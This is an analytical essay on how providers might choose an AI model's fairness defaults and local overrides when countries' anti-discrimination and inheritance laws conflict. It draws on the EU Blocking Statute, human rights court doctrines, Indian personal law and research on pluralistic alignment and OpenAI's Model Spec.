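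The U.S. Embassy in Copenhagen's *Certification Regarding Compliance with Applicable Federal Anti-Discrimination Law* required less than the letters implied. It has a box for companies to confirm that they run no DEI programmes that violate "any applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws". Title VII doesn't apply to a Danish company's work in Denmark unless an American employer controls the company, so most recipients could have signed truthfully without changing anything.

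Signing was still risky because the form made the certification relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors over false claims for money. The Covington lawyers thought such a case might well fail but would be expensive to defend. They also warned that the government could end a contract for its own convenience, or refuse new ones, without proving that anyone had broken the law.

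On April 1, after foreign governments complained, the State Department reportedly narrowed the certification requirement to US-controlled companies that employ US citizens. This change, described in Sullivan & Cromwell's *U.S. Embassies Demand Contractors Operating in Certain European Countries Certify Compliance* (2025), brought the requirement roughly into line with Title VII.

Some companies with offices on both sides of the Atlantic had already dropped their hiring targets in the United States and kept them in Europe, and some had removed diversity language from their American websites but left it on their European ones. Others had given up targets in both places, especially those in the United Kingdom, and a few had ended all their programmes.

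A newer order, issued on March 26, 2026, may be harder for companies to handle. The White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026) requires agencies to add a clause to their contracts and subcontracts stating that the contractor "will not engage in any racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order defines these activities broadly, as unequal treatment by race or ethnicity in matters such as hiring, promotion and training, according to Latham & Watkins' *Executive Order Proposes New Contract Clause Regarding DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026). Contractors that break the clause can lose their contracts and be barred from future ones. In April 2026, the Justice Department announced its first False Claims Act settlement over DEI practices.

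The 2025 form depended on which federal laws were "applicable", but the 2026 clause uses the order's own definition. A foreign supplier might therefore not be exempt just because Title VII doesn't apply to it. Inside Government Contracts' *New "Addressing DEI Discrimination" Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order concerns race specifically, so it would cover South African employment equity measures but probably not European targets for women. If an embassy put the clause in a contract with a large caterer in Pretoria, the caterer might have to choose between the contract and its duties under South African law. Agencies are required to add the clause only as far as the law permits, so there is room to argue that it shouldn't apply in South Africa.

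### Laws against obeying another country's law

Some governments forbid companies to comply with a foreign law. The EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation, prohibits EU companies from complying with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses caused by the sanctions. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

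The leading case is *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2021. After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch early. The Telekom group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank argued that the termination was unlawful because it was meant to comply with American sanctions.

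The court held that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has given the company an order. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence initially suggests that it did so to comply with the listed sanctions, the company has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a national court can declare the termination void, unless that would have disproportionate effects on the company. The court should weigh the size of the company's possible losses and whether it had asked the Commission for permission to comply.

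The ruling limits how far companies can avoid conflicting rules by withdrawing, since Telekom's alleged violation was its attempt to end its dealings with the bank. The outcome also depends on motive, as it does in American discrimination law. Telekom could lawfully have dropped the bank for being unprofitable, but not because of American sanctions.

If a company tells its customer-screening model to reject Iranian banks "because of US sanctions," that instruction is written evidence that the company is acting for a reason the Blocking Statute forbids. Removing the explanation but keeping the instruction would not make the practice lawful.

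The Blocking Statute doesn't cover discrimination law, so it gave no protection to the companies that received the 2025 letters. The EU could add other foreign laws to the statute's annex. That would strengthen a company's excuse for disobeying the US government, but it would remove the option of quietly complying.

### National and worldwide removal of online content

Internet companies have had to decide whether one country's rule should change what people see everywhere. In 2015 CNIL, the French data protection authority, told Google that when someone won the right to have a link removed from searches for their name, Google had to remove it from every version of its search engine. Google removed such links only from its European versions and offered to also block them for users in the person's own country. CNIL fined Google 100,000 euros.

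In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not require Google to remove links from its search results worldwide. The court reasoned that countries balance privacy and access to information differently, and that EU legislators had not clearly chosen to apply their balance outside the EU. Google had to remove the links from its versions for all member states, and to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in the EU from reaching them through other versions. But the court added that EU law doesn't prohibit worldwide removal either, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved.

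Nine days later, the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*. A Facebook user had called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and Austrian courts found the post defamatory. The Court of Justice held that the EU's directive on online services does not stop a national court from ordering a platform to remove such a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. The order can also cover posts with essentially the same message, as long as the platform doesn't have to assess for itself whether they are unlawful.

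The two rulings are compatible, since neither requires worldwide removal or prevents national courts from ordering it. If many courts did so, the world's most restrictive speech laws would apply to everyone. A judge who limits an order to one country accepts that determined users there will get around it. The *Google* ruling allows this, since it requires only that users be seriously discouraged from doing so.

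Platforms generally prefer to block content by country. In January 2012, Twitter introduced a system that hid a post in the country whose law forbade it and left it visible elsewhere. It first used the system that October, against a neo-Nazi group in Germany. German users saw a notice that Twitter had withheld the account in their country. With a silent deletion, they would not have known that anything was missing or that the reason was local.

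### Human rights when national law conflicts

Some local laws require a company to do things it considers seriously wrong. Under Principle 23 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". According to the commentary, they should do this as far as the circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

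The *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, last updated in 2023, make obeying domestic law a company's first obligation. If that law conflicts with the guidelines, the company should honour the guidelines as fully as it can without breaking the law.

Neither text tells a company exactly what to do, but under both, a local law doesn't settle the matter. The company first has to find out how much the law requires. A travel company in Kampala that fears prosecution for "promoting" homosexuality could plan a trip for any two adults without asking about their relationship. It could also avoid keeping records from which someone might infer a customer's sexual orientation. These steps might not remove all the legal risk, but they would avoid much of the discrimination involved in refusing service outright.

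The two texts help much less with Chicago and Johannesburg. The OECD guidelines oppose discrimination at work but make an exception for selection that furthers established government policies on equal opportunity. A South African employer's preference can fit that exception, so a company can respect the guidelines in both cities while following different rules.

### What transfers to a model

Of the ways multinational companies handle incompatible rules, keeping separate practices for each country transfers best to a general AI model. A personnel department needs people in each country to do this, but a provider can easily change a model's instructions for each request. That weakens the usual excuse for applying one country's strict rule everywhere, at least where the instructions work reliably.

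The foreign-laws defence is a good test for requests to depart from a general rule against discrimination. If a deployer asks a model to exclude women from a post because local law requires it, the provider can ask which law requires this, whether it is in force, and whether the deployer could obey it in a less discriminatory way. The EEOC's 50-dollar fee shows why the last question matters. A customer's preference should not be enough. The defence fits positive action less well, because many countries permit positive action without requiring it, and a provider that accepted only legal compulsion would block much lawful practice.

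Blocking content by country only partly works for AI models. Twitter could hide a particular post, but a model can produce the same content again in different words, so its provider has to restrict a whole kind of answer. Posts are also normally blocked based on where the reader is, whereas a model that shortlists job candidates should follow the rules of the place where the job is.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from a country. Once a provider has published the weights, it cannot take them back from a country or make people who downloaded them adopt a correction.

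People should handle legal challenges. RFE/RL asked its works council for an exemption, appealed to a court and tried to renegotiate the contract. A company bound by the Blocking Statute can apply for permission. A model has no standing to do any of this. If it ignored a statute because it judged the statute invalid, the deployer would face the penalty without having chosen the risk.

Unlike a shared model, multinational companies also have a separate subsidiary in each country, with local managers who answer for its decisions. Sharing a model could weaken that separation. If an American parent company makes its foreign subsidiary screen applicants with the parent's model, under instructions written at headquarters, that is some evidence of interrelated operations and central control of labour relations, two of the four factors that can bring a foreign subsidiary under Title VII. Using a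 common model could therefore help create the conflict that the company then has to manage.

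## What legal pluralism offers when no legal order has the last word

Conflict-of-laws rules and most company policies end with somebody choosing one rule, but sometimes nobody has the authority to choose for everyone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg both claim the final word on fundamental rights in Germany, and no higher court can decide between them. Scholars call this legal pluralism and have studied how courts and communities deal with it.

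### Weak and strong pluralism

In *Legal Pluralism*, Merry (1988) gives the usual definition of the term as two or more legal systems coexisting in the same social field, such as a village, a factory or a whole country. She counts the internal rules of companies and universities as legal systems, and admits that using "legal" this broadly risks covering every form of social control. A provider can avoid most of this problem by keeping binding fairness rules separate from other fairness norms.

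In *What is Legal Pluralism?* (Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law, 1986), John Griffiths attacked the belief that only states make law. He called pluralism weak when a state prescribes different rules for different groups, as India does for inheritance. In strong pluralism, legal systems don't depend on each other's permission. The Catholic Church, for example, still regards a couple as married after a civil court has divorced them. Woodman, another scholar of the subject, would count both kinds as legal pluralism, since state law also shapes what people do.

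In *Global Legal Pluralism*, Michaels treats whether one legal order depends on another as a matter of perspective. For a state, religious law needs the state's recognition, but from the perspective of Islamic law, the state needs recognition by Islam. A provider that lists the laws and customs its model will follow acts like the state in weak pluralism, and a community missing from the list will consider its own rules just as binding as before.

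Berman (2007) argues in *Global Legal Pluralism* that conflict between legal systems is unavoidable, and that institutions should manage it instead of trying to end it. Several of the mechanisms he surveys are already in use.

### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights applies one convention to 46 countries. It leaves each country some room, called the margin of appreciation, to apply a right in its own way. The size of the margin depends partly on how far the member states agree on the issue, and it is wider when they agree less. The court can still make the final ruling.

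A series of British cases shows how the margin can shrink. In *Rees* (1986), the court accepted Britain's refusal to change a trans man's birth certificate, but added that the need for legal measures should be "kept under review". In 1997 it considered Britain's refusal to register another trans man as the father of a child his partner had conceived with donor sperm. The court found no common European standard, allowed Britain a wide margin and ruled in its favour. In *Goodwin* (2002), it held that Britain was violating the convention by refusing to recognise trans people's gender in law.

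The doctrine keeps the court from moving far ahead of national opinion. The court's hints give governments time to change their laws, but people like Rees lose their cases in the meantime. This method gives the least protection to minorities whose rights many governments dispute, though they may need it most.

### *Solange* and *Bosphorus*

Courts can also defer to each other conditionally. A German trading company forfeited a deposit under a European Community rule because it had not exported all the maize meal its licence covered. It challenged the rule, and in 1974 Germany's Constitutional Court held that it would check Community law against the German constitution as long as ("solange") the Community had no comparable catalogue of fundamental rights. But it upheld the deposit rule.

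By 1986 the Community's own court had developed its protection of fundamental rights, and the German court reversed its presumption. It would stop checking European rules as long as European protection remained broadly comparable to Germany's. In 2000 it rejected a challenge to European rules on banana imports because nobody had shown that protection had declined in general.

The Strasbourg court used similar reasoning in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). Ireland had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from Yugoslavia's national carrier, because a European regulation on sanctions required it. The judgment, available on BAILII, a free database of case law, proceeds in steps:

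1. A state remains responsible for what its authorities do, even when European law leaves them no choice.
2. If the European Community protects rights in a comparable way, both in its rules and in how it enforces them, the court presumes that a state merely carrying out its Community obligations has respected the convention.
3. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in the particular case was "manifestly deficient".

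The airline lost. Six judges agreed with the result but objected that the majority had reviewed the Community's system in the abstract. *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR* (Imamović, 2024) argues that the court should abandon the presumption once the EU joins the convention.

In a guide to its case law, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) explains that the presumption applies only if the national authorities had no discretion and the EU's own system of review has been able to operate. Belgium failed the first condition in 2011 because it had sent an asylum seeker back to Greece under an EU regulation that also allowed Belgium to keep him.

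The German and Strasbourg tests treat a single bad result differently, which matters to a provider. Under the 1986 ruling, one bad result was not enough to end the German court's deference, although the court has since reserved the power to protect human dignity in individual cases. The Strasbourg test has always allowed an exception for a single case. This is better for the person affected, but applying it requires someone to examine individual cases.

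The German court also defers to Strasbourg only conditionally. It says German courts must take Strasbourg's judgments into account, but not follow them where they conflict with the German constitution. Berman, drawing on research by Nico Krisch, reports that the two courts have nevertheless cooperated closely and seldom clashed.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one legal system accepts another's decision without re-examining it. American states must accept each other's court judgments this way. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court required Mississippi to enforce a Missouri judgment for a debt from gambling on cotton prices, even though Mississippi law prohibited such gambling and the Missouri court had misunderstood that law. In *Global Legal Pluralism as a Normative Project*, Berman (2018) defends this kind of result and argues that a working system of cooperation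 between states is worth more than one state's interest in a single case.

EU countries surrender suspects and convicted prisoners to each other under European arrest warrants. The surrendering country has to presume that the other country respects human rights, as Pergantis explains in *Recalibrating the ‘Strict Obligations’ Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*. He considers the resulting Strasbourg case law consistent but unfair to applicants.

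The presumption can fail, however. *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (Julié and Fauvarque, 2021) reports the first Strasbourg judgment to find that carrying out such a warrant violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. French judges had sent Moldovan to Romania despite solid evidence of severe overcrowding in the prison where he would be held.

Mutual recognition saves work where both jurisdictions apply similar standards. It would help a company that uses one hiring test in France and Spain much more than a company that uses one test in Chicago and Johannesburg.

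### When the law follows the person

A state can also let a community govern some matters itself. If the community lives in one area, the state can give it a regional government. If its members are scattered, the state can apply a personal law, which follows them wherever they live in the country. According to Michaels, community membership was the most important factor in deciding which law applied to a person before the rise of the modern state. Much of India's family law still depends on community membership.

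Suppose a man dies in Mumbai without a will. His parents are dead, and he leaves a widow, one son and two daughters. He earned all his property himself, and it is worth 2.88 million rupees after debts. How his family divides it depends on his religion.

| The man's religion | Rules that apply | Widow (rupees) | Son (rupees) | Each daughter (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | Hindu Succession Act, 1956 | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
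| Christian | Indian Succession Act, 1925 | 960,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Sunni Muslim | Hanafi school of Islamic law | 360,000 | 1,260,000 | 630,000 |

Three families living in the same building could divide an inheritance in three different ways. In the Hindu family, the widow and children take equal shares. In the Christian family, the widow takes a third, and the children divide the rest equally. In the Muslim family, the widow takes an eighth, and the son gets twice as much as each daughter.

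If the couple had married under the secular Special Marriage Act, the Indian Succession Act would govern the estate and the Muslim widow's share would rise to 960,000 rupees. The applicable law still depends a little on where people live, because the state of Uttarakhand introduced a uniform civil code for most of its residents in January 2025.

A model can't answer the family's question just from the fact that the man died in India. It also needs the family to tell it his religion and how he married. If its provider had trained it never to consider religion, because religion is a protected characteristic in hiring, it would get the law wrong. Guessing his religion from his surname would be risky, since a wrong guess could change the widow's share by hundreds of thousands of rupees.

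An instruction to "apply religious law to family matters" would be too broad for Israel. Religious courts there decide whether a couple is married or divorced, but a civil statute governs inheritance for everyone, and a religious court can handle an estate only if all the parties agree. Religious and state rules can also govern different parts of the same case, with awkward results. Berman cites a 1988 Sri Lankan ruling that a Muslim couple could adopt a child under state law but could not give the child inheritance rights, because Islamic law did not recognise adoption.

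### Objections and replies

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the political theorist Ayelet Shachar made the best-known objection to community autonomy. When a state lets a group govern its own membership or family law, the group's weaker members, often women, may suffer. She discusses the case of Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico who married a Navajo man. The Pueblo denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders but granted it to the children of men who did. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Martinez could not challenge this rule in federal court.

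A woman who leaves her group may lose her home and family, and Martinez wanted her children to belong to hers. These are problems for some defenders of autonomy, who reply that unhappy members can leave. Shachar proposes dividing authority within a single dispute. A religious body might decide whether a couple is divorced while the state decides how they share their property, and a member could turn to the state if the group failed to provide a remedy.

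India's courts and Parliament have fought over a similar division. In 1985 the Supreme Court awarded maintenance to Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman, under a general statute. After protests, Parliament passed a law that seemed to limit a former husband's duty to support his ex-wife to about three months after the divorce. In 2001 the court upheld that law, but interpreted it as requiring him to provide fairly for her future within those three months.

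People may also shop for a favourable forum, like the litigants Shahar discusses in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, who manoeuvre between courts. In Israel, for example, divorcing Jewish couples have often raced to file first because rabbinical and civil courts can both decide property disputes. Choice can be useful, as it is for Indian couples under the Special Marriage Act, but it is more troubling when the stronger party chooses after a dispute has begun. A recruiter who reruns a ranking under another country's rules does something similar, so the deployer has one more reason to fix the place of work in advance.

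It is often unclear who may speak for a community. Merry describes Francis Snyder's research on rice farmers in Senegal, where colonial officials learned the local law from intermediaries and accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about land ownership. The resulting "customary law" was partly a colonial creation. A provider that relies on one religious body, or on what its model learned in training, could make the same mistake.

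Minimum standards also raise a question of legitimacy. Colonial governments in Africa accepted local customs unless they were "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience". This test was much like the public policy exception, except that the colonisers decided what good conscience required. A company in California that sets a worldwide minimum invites the same criticism. It could defend that minimum better if it could cite a treaty that the country concerned had signed.

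Critics also complain that pluralism describes disagreement without resolving it. Michaels finds no reason in Berman's account to prefer one device to another in advance. A contributor to Opinio Juris's *Berman Book Discussion* (2012) argues that constitutional approaches settle more, because they at least offer ways to coordinate legal systems. Berman concedes that his devices don't determine the right answer in particular cases, but thinks provisional compromises may sometimes be the best anyone can do.

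The criticism is justified for the theory as a whole but less justified for some of the devices. The airline in *Bosphorus* got a definite answer, because a presumption settles ordinary cases and comes with a stated test for overturning it.

### Devices that could become instructions

A provider could adapt the margin of appreciation by telling its model to follow local rules that meet a minimum standard, and by giving those rules more latitude where countries disagree. Its staff would have to record in advance how far countries agree. They might note that countries differ widely on hiring preferences for under-represented groups, and let the model follow local law there. Far fewer countries allow employers to reject women simply for being women, so a request to do that would have to pass the stricter test based on the foreign-laws defence.

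Recognition of equivalent protection could work in a similar way. Suppose a deployer in Spain wants to use screening criteria that a French authority has already reviewed for discrimination. The model could accept that review if the provider's staff had confirmed that:

- the French rules cover the same protected characteristics
- the authority examined these criteria for this kind of job
- rejected applicants have somewhere to complain.

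The model would still stop and refer the case to a person if something had obviously gone wrong, such as the rejection of every applicant over 50.

Deciding what counts as "manifestly deficient" takes judgement about a rule's purpose. Hernandez Delgado points out that a system that can follow the spirit of the law needs the kind of contested moral reasoning that supporters of law-following AI hoped to avoid. A specific trigger, such as the one for applicants over 50, makes the decision easier but misses failures that nobody anticipated.

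Berman also suggests questions for decision-makers, including whether other systems of rules are involved and whether it would be more appropriate for someone else to decide. A provider can easily put these questions in a system prompt. They would help a model identify cases to refer, but not resolve them.

Other parts of pluralism depend on institutions that a model lacks. The German court's conditions mattered because it could have refused to apply European law, and European judges had years to respond. A model that declines a request in one conversation puts no comparable pressure on a legislature. The British cases on trans rights depended on later applicants being able to bring the same question back to the court. A rejected job applicant can't appeal to the model that ranked her, and she may not know that a model ranked her at all.

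Shachar's remedy likewise requires another authority people can turn to. Without one, those responsible can blame each other. Michaels cites research by Shalini Randeria showing that overlapping legal systems let those responsible pass on the blame for failing to act. In the same way, a provider could blame the deployer's instructions while the deployer blamed the model. A deployer whose model defers to local rules should therefore name a person to hear complaints, with the power to change the result.

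## Choosing the model's default values

A model can defer to a local rule only if it can identify one. Often it can't, for example because a manager has pasted in some CVs without naming a country, or because the provider's knowledge base has no entry on a small country's housing law. The model's default is what it does when no instruction or local rule requires something else.

Every provider's model has defaults, even if the provider never discusses them, because training leaves a model with some tendencies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. The company expects even very capable models to need such guidance, since intelligence alone doesn't settle ethical trade-offs. That seems right for fairness rules, because a model that had memorised every employment statute would still have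 to choose which one to apply to a job in an unnamed country.

### Two requests from an unnamed country

Suppose a manager asks the model, "Is it fair to prefer a woman for this post?" and a letting agent tells it to rank twenty prospective tenants by religion, but neither mentions a country.

An American employer generally may not prefer a woman because of her sex, except under the kind of voluntary plan the Supreme Court allowed in *Johnson*. British law lets an employer choose a woman over an equally qualified man if women are under-represented, but not as a blanket policy. In South Africa, an employment equity plan may call for such a preference.

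The US Fair Housing Act forbids most landlords to discriminate by religion. It exempts some small owner-occupied buildings and some housing run by religious organisations. India has no general statute that stops private landlords from choosing tenants by religion. In 2005 its Supreme Court upheld an Ahmedabad housing cooperative's bylaw admitting only Parsis, a Zoroastrian community.

The table shows how six possible defaults would handle the two requests, assuming an American provider.

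| Default | Preferring a woman | Ranking tenants by religion |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's home law | Usually unlawful, so the model advises against it | Refuses, with narrow exceptions |
| The strictest rule anywhere | Advises against it, although some laws call for it | Refuses |
| A minimum from human rights law | Acceptable as a temporary step towards equality | Refuses |
| Values shared across cultures | No clear answer | No clear answer |
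| The majority view in the user's country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country, and might comply |
| Setting out the differing rules | Explains how the answer varies | Explains the laws but produces no ranking |

### The provider's home law and the strictest rule

A provider's lawyers know its home law, which an elected legislature may have written. An American provider's model probably also knows American law best, since Curran and colleagues found fewer errors in summaries of Los Angeles law than in summaries of London or Sydney law.

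People in other countries, however, had no vote on the home country's law. If an American model may apply American law in Johannesburg by default, a Chinese model may apply Chinese law in Chicago, and few Americans would accept that. Home law can also change quickly. A model that followed US enforcement policy would have changed its advice to managers worldwide in 2026. A defender could reply that every default comes from somewhere, and that critics can at least look up a statute. Being able to look up the law is a good reason to prefer it to unwritten values, but it doesn't make the law suitable for other countries.

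The strictest rule is a better default than a permanent worldwide policy. A model that doesn't know which law covers a decision can avoid most violations by obeying the strictest prohibition until someone tells it the location. This works reasonably well for the tenants but fails for the manager's question, where some countries call for what others forbid. It's also a poor guide to opinions, because one legislature's ban doesn't show that a preference is unfair. The provider could answer both objections by using the rule only for decisions about people and letting deployers replace it once they state where the decision takes effect.

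### A minimum from human rights treaties

More than 170 countries are parties to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 26 requires the law to prohibit discrimination on grounds including sex and religion. A provider that refuses to rank tenants by religion can therefore cite a commitment most governments have made, rather than its staff's convictions. The refusal also fits Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

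The treaties leave the manager's question largely open. Under Article 4 of the UN convention on discrimination against women, temporary measures to speed up real equality between the sexes are not discrimination, but governments should end them once they achieve their purpose. The convention on racial discrimination has a similar provision. An employer can meet this standard whether or not it gives preference to a woman. The United States has ratified the convention on race but not the one on women.

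Treaties bind states, and their wording needs interpretation before a model can use it. The 1966 covenant lists "property" among its prohibited grounds. Read literally, that might stop a landlord from checking whether a tenant can afford the rent. The UN committee that monitors the covenant avoids this by accepting distinctions with reasonable and objective criteria and a legitimate aim, but someone still has to apply that test. Kolt and colleagues also note that designers have trouble building concepts from international law, such as human rights, into AI systems.

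Some governments have not accepted the treaties in full. China signed the 1966 covenant but has not ratified it, and many countries attached reservations to the convention on women. In these countries, the provider has a weaker claim to be applying an agreed standard. But a minimum only has to exclude clear wrongs, and human rights law does that better than the other candidates. It can't serve as the whole default, because it leaves so much lawful disagreement unresolved.

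### Shared values and majority opinion

Some values seem to be very widely shared. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, examined ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, including returning favours, helping one's group, deferring to superiors and dividing disputed resources fairly. In 961 of 962 cases, people in the society regarded the behaviour as good.

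A default built on such values would have broad support but would settle very little. A landlord who favours applicants of their own religion could claim to be helping their group, while a rejected tenant could appeal to fair division. Lim and Akdemir found the same difficulty with official statements about fairness, which use similar words for different ideas. Shared values may help more with procedure than with results, since few people anywhere would defend a landlord who lied about the reason for a rejection or changed the criteria for one applicant.

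Following the majority view in the user's country avoids imposing the provider's morality on people who reject it, but discrimination law exists partly to protect people from majorities. In the World Values Survey, large majorities in Egypt and very few Swedes have agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Egypt's constitution forbids discrimination by sex, so a model that followed majority opinion there would contradict the country's own law.

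An employer has to obey the constitution even if, as defenders of the majority default could argue, it expresses an elite's ideals more than the public's. A model can still report public opinion, especially to a manager who wants to know how colleagues might react to an appointment, without treating it as permission to disobey the constitution.

### Setting out the differing rules

If the model takes no side, the manager learns that the answer depends on the country and can say which country applies. The model doesn't have to rank legal systems, and the manager can still disagree with all of them.

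Critics can fairly say that this default isn't neutral, because somebody decides which positions to include and how much space each gets. Presenting both sides of slavery, for example, would itself be a moral choice. A provider can handle such cases by adding a human rights minimum to this default, so that the model describes disagreement only where the minimum allows it.

The default also fails when the user wants a decision. A model that answers the letting agent by describing American and Indian law has refused the task. Refusing may well be right here, but the provider should recognise it as a refusal and justify it as one.

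### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers call the attempt to build models that serve people with different values pluralistic alignment. The term comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), in which Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name refers to the Overton window, the set of views that a public considers acceptable.
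- A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to. A manager could ask how a supporter of employment equity would judge the preference.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of that population thinks the preference is fair, the model gives that answer 60% of the time.

Overton pluralism resembles setting out the differing rules, while a provider needs steerable pluralism for local overrides, which replace the default in one jurisdiction. Distributional pluralism improves on the majority default by letting minority views appear. That is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be harmful in decisions about people. Suppose 30% of a country's adults think landlords may choose tenants by religion. A model that matched this distribution would use religion in about 300 of every 1,000 rankings,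 and an applicant's chance of a home would depend on a random draw.

Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary alignment training can make a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. This isn't surprising, because such training generally rewards the responses that raters prefer.

In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng and colleagues proposed a technical remedy. They connected a general model to several smaller models, each trained on text from a different community. The general model could summarise the smaller models' comments to show a range of views, select one comment to adopt a particular perspective, or combine their probabilities to match the spread of views in a population. The result still depends on which communities get a model.

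Presenting a range of views is difficult even within one country. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well the answers of eight models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped similar views and calculated the share of groups each model represented adequately. Average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean every group felt represented. Newer models may do better, but a provider that relies on this default should check whether its model presents the main positions.

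### Whose views models reflect

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did the best-known early work on this question in 2023. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international opinion surveys in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, and compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. A model could favor the majority's answer and still score badly. For example, a probability of 99% for an answer that 60% of people chose would understate how much people disagreed.

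By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country made its answers more like those of people there, but it sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the views of people who speak it. By contrast, Wang and Suresh found that language strongly affects which country's institutions a model describes. A model answering in Chinese can describe Chinese institutions without adopting the opinions most common in China.

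More recent work suggests that models still share a narrow range of values. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the responses of 21 leading models. It also identified a weakness in the usual way of collecting feedback, which is to show people several responses from a model and ask which they prefer. If all the responses express similar values, people can't show that they prefer different values. Recruiting raters in more countries won't help much unless the responses they compare also differ in the values they express.

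Surveys may be a poor way to measure a model's values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that results changed substantially with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a country on some issues also didn't predict its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

This criticism is strong enough that a questionnaire doesn't justify saying a model has "American values". But it doesn't show that models treat everyone's views equally. A model's survey answers also don't predict how it will rank people. Models favoured some names over others in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, and a model could do this even if it endorsed equal treatment in every survey. Survey evidence is therefore useful mainly for choosing defaults for opinions.

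### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

A provider can also ask the public what the default should be. OpenAI did this in its collective alignment project and published the results in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from different parts of the world read prompts on which people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained why. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, its public document describing how it wants its models to behave. It compared the two sets of rankings.

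The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged. It also released the data, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

The comparison is more informative than a general question about values, because people had to judge particular responses. But average agreement can hide strong disagreement within one country. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for a percentage is about 3 percentage points. If only 50 of them are from one country, the margin for that country is about 14 points, and it's larger for a religious minority there. The participants also weren't a random sample of humanity, and people who don't read English had little chance of taking part.

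The survey is also only advisory, since OpenAI decides which results to adopt. OpenAI describes such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. That seems too strong for a survey of this size, but the survey is better evidence of what people will tolerate than a group of employees could provide from their own experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the rulebook's latest version.

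### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers can change many of the defaults, but only OpenAI can change rules at the highest level, called "root". The October 2025 version puts its main fairness rule at that level (OpenAI, 2025). When the model helps someone make a decision, it should not discriminate or show a preference based on protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". OpenAI's example of an exception is an age restriction on a service. In another example, the model should give the same score to two identical proofs of the Pythagorean theorem that a user asks it to grade, one by Mike and one by Maria.

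Separate rules apply when the model discusses moral questions. For most of them, it should explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong. If asked whether it believes in affirmative action, for example, the model could present supporters' arguments about historical inequality and critics' argument that such preferences are themselves discrimination.

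This version handles both requests reasonably well at first sight. The manager gets an account of the different positions, and the agent doesn't get the ranking, since neither law nor context normally requires a landlord to consider religion. OpenAI's most general principles also forbid using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", which could describe a letting company screening thousands of applicants by religion.

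OpenAI's phrase "contextually required" is difficult to apply because British law permits an employer to prefer an equally qualified woman but never requires it. A model that read "required" narrowly would refuse to apply a preference that Parliament deliberately allowed. A model could treat a South African employer's equity plan as part of what is "contextually required", but OpenAI doesn't explain what the phrase covers.

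The passage also does not specify whose law counts. If one country's law requires a preference and another's forbids it, the exception could apply under the first and not under the second. When two root-level rules conflict, OpenAI instructs the model to default to inaction, which leaves the employer to deal with the conflict.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the objective approach to questions remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This counts against the majority default, because being in Cairo or Stockholm is no reason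 to assume that a user wants the popular opinion there.

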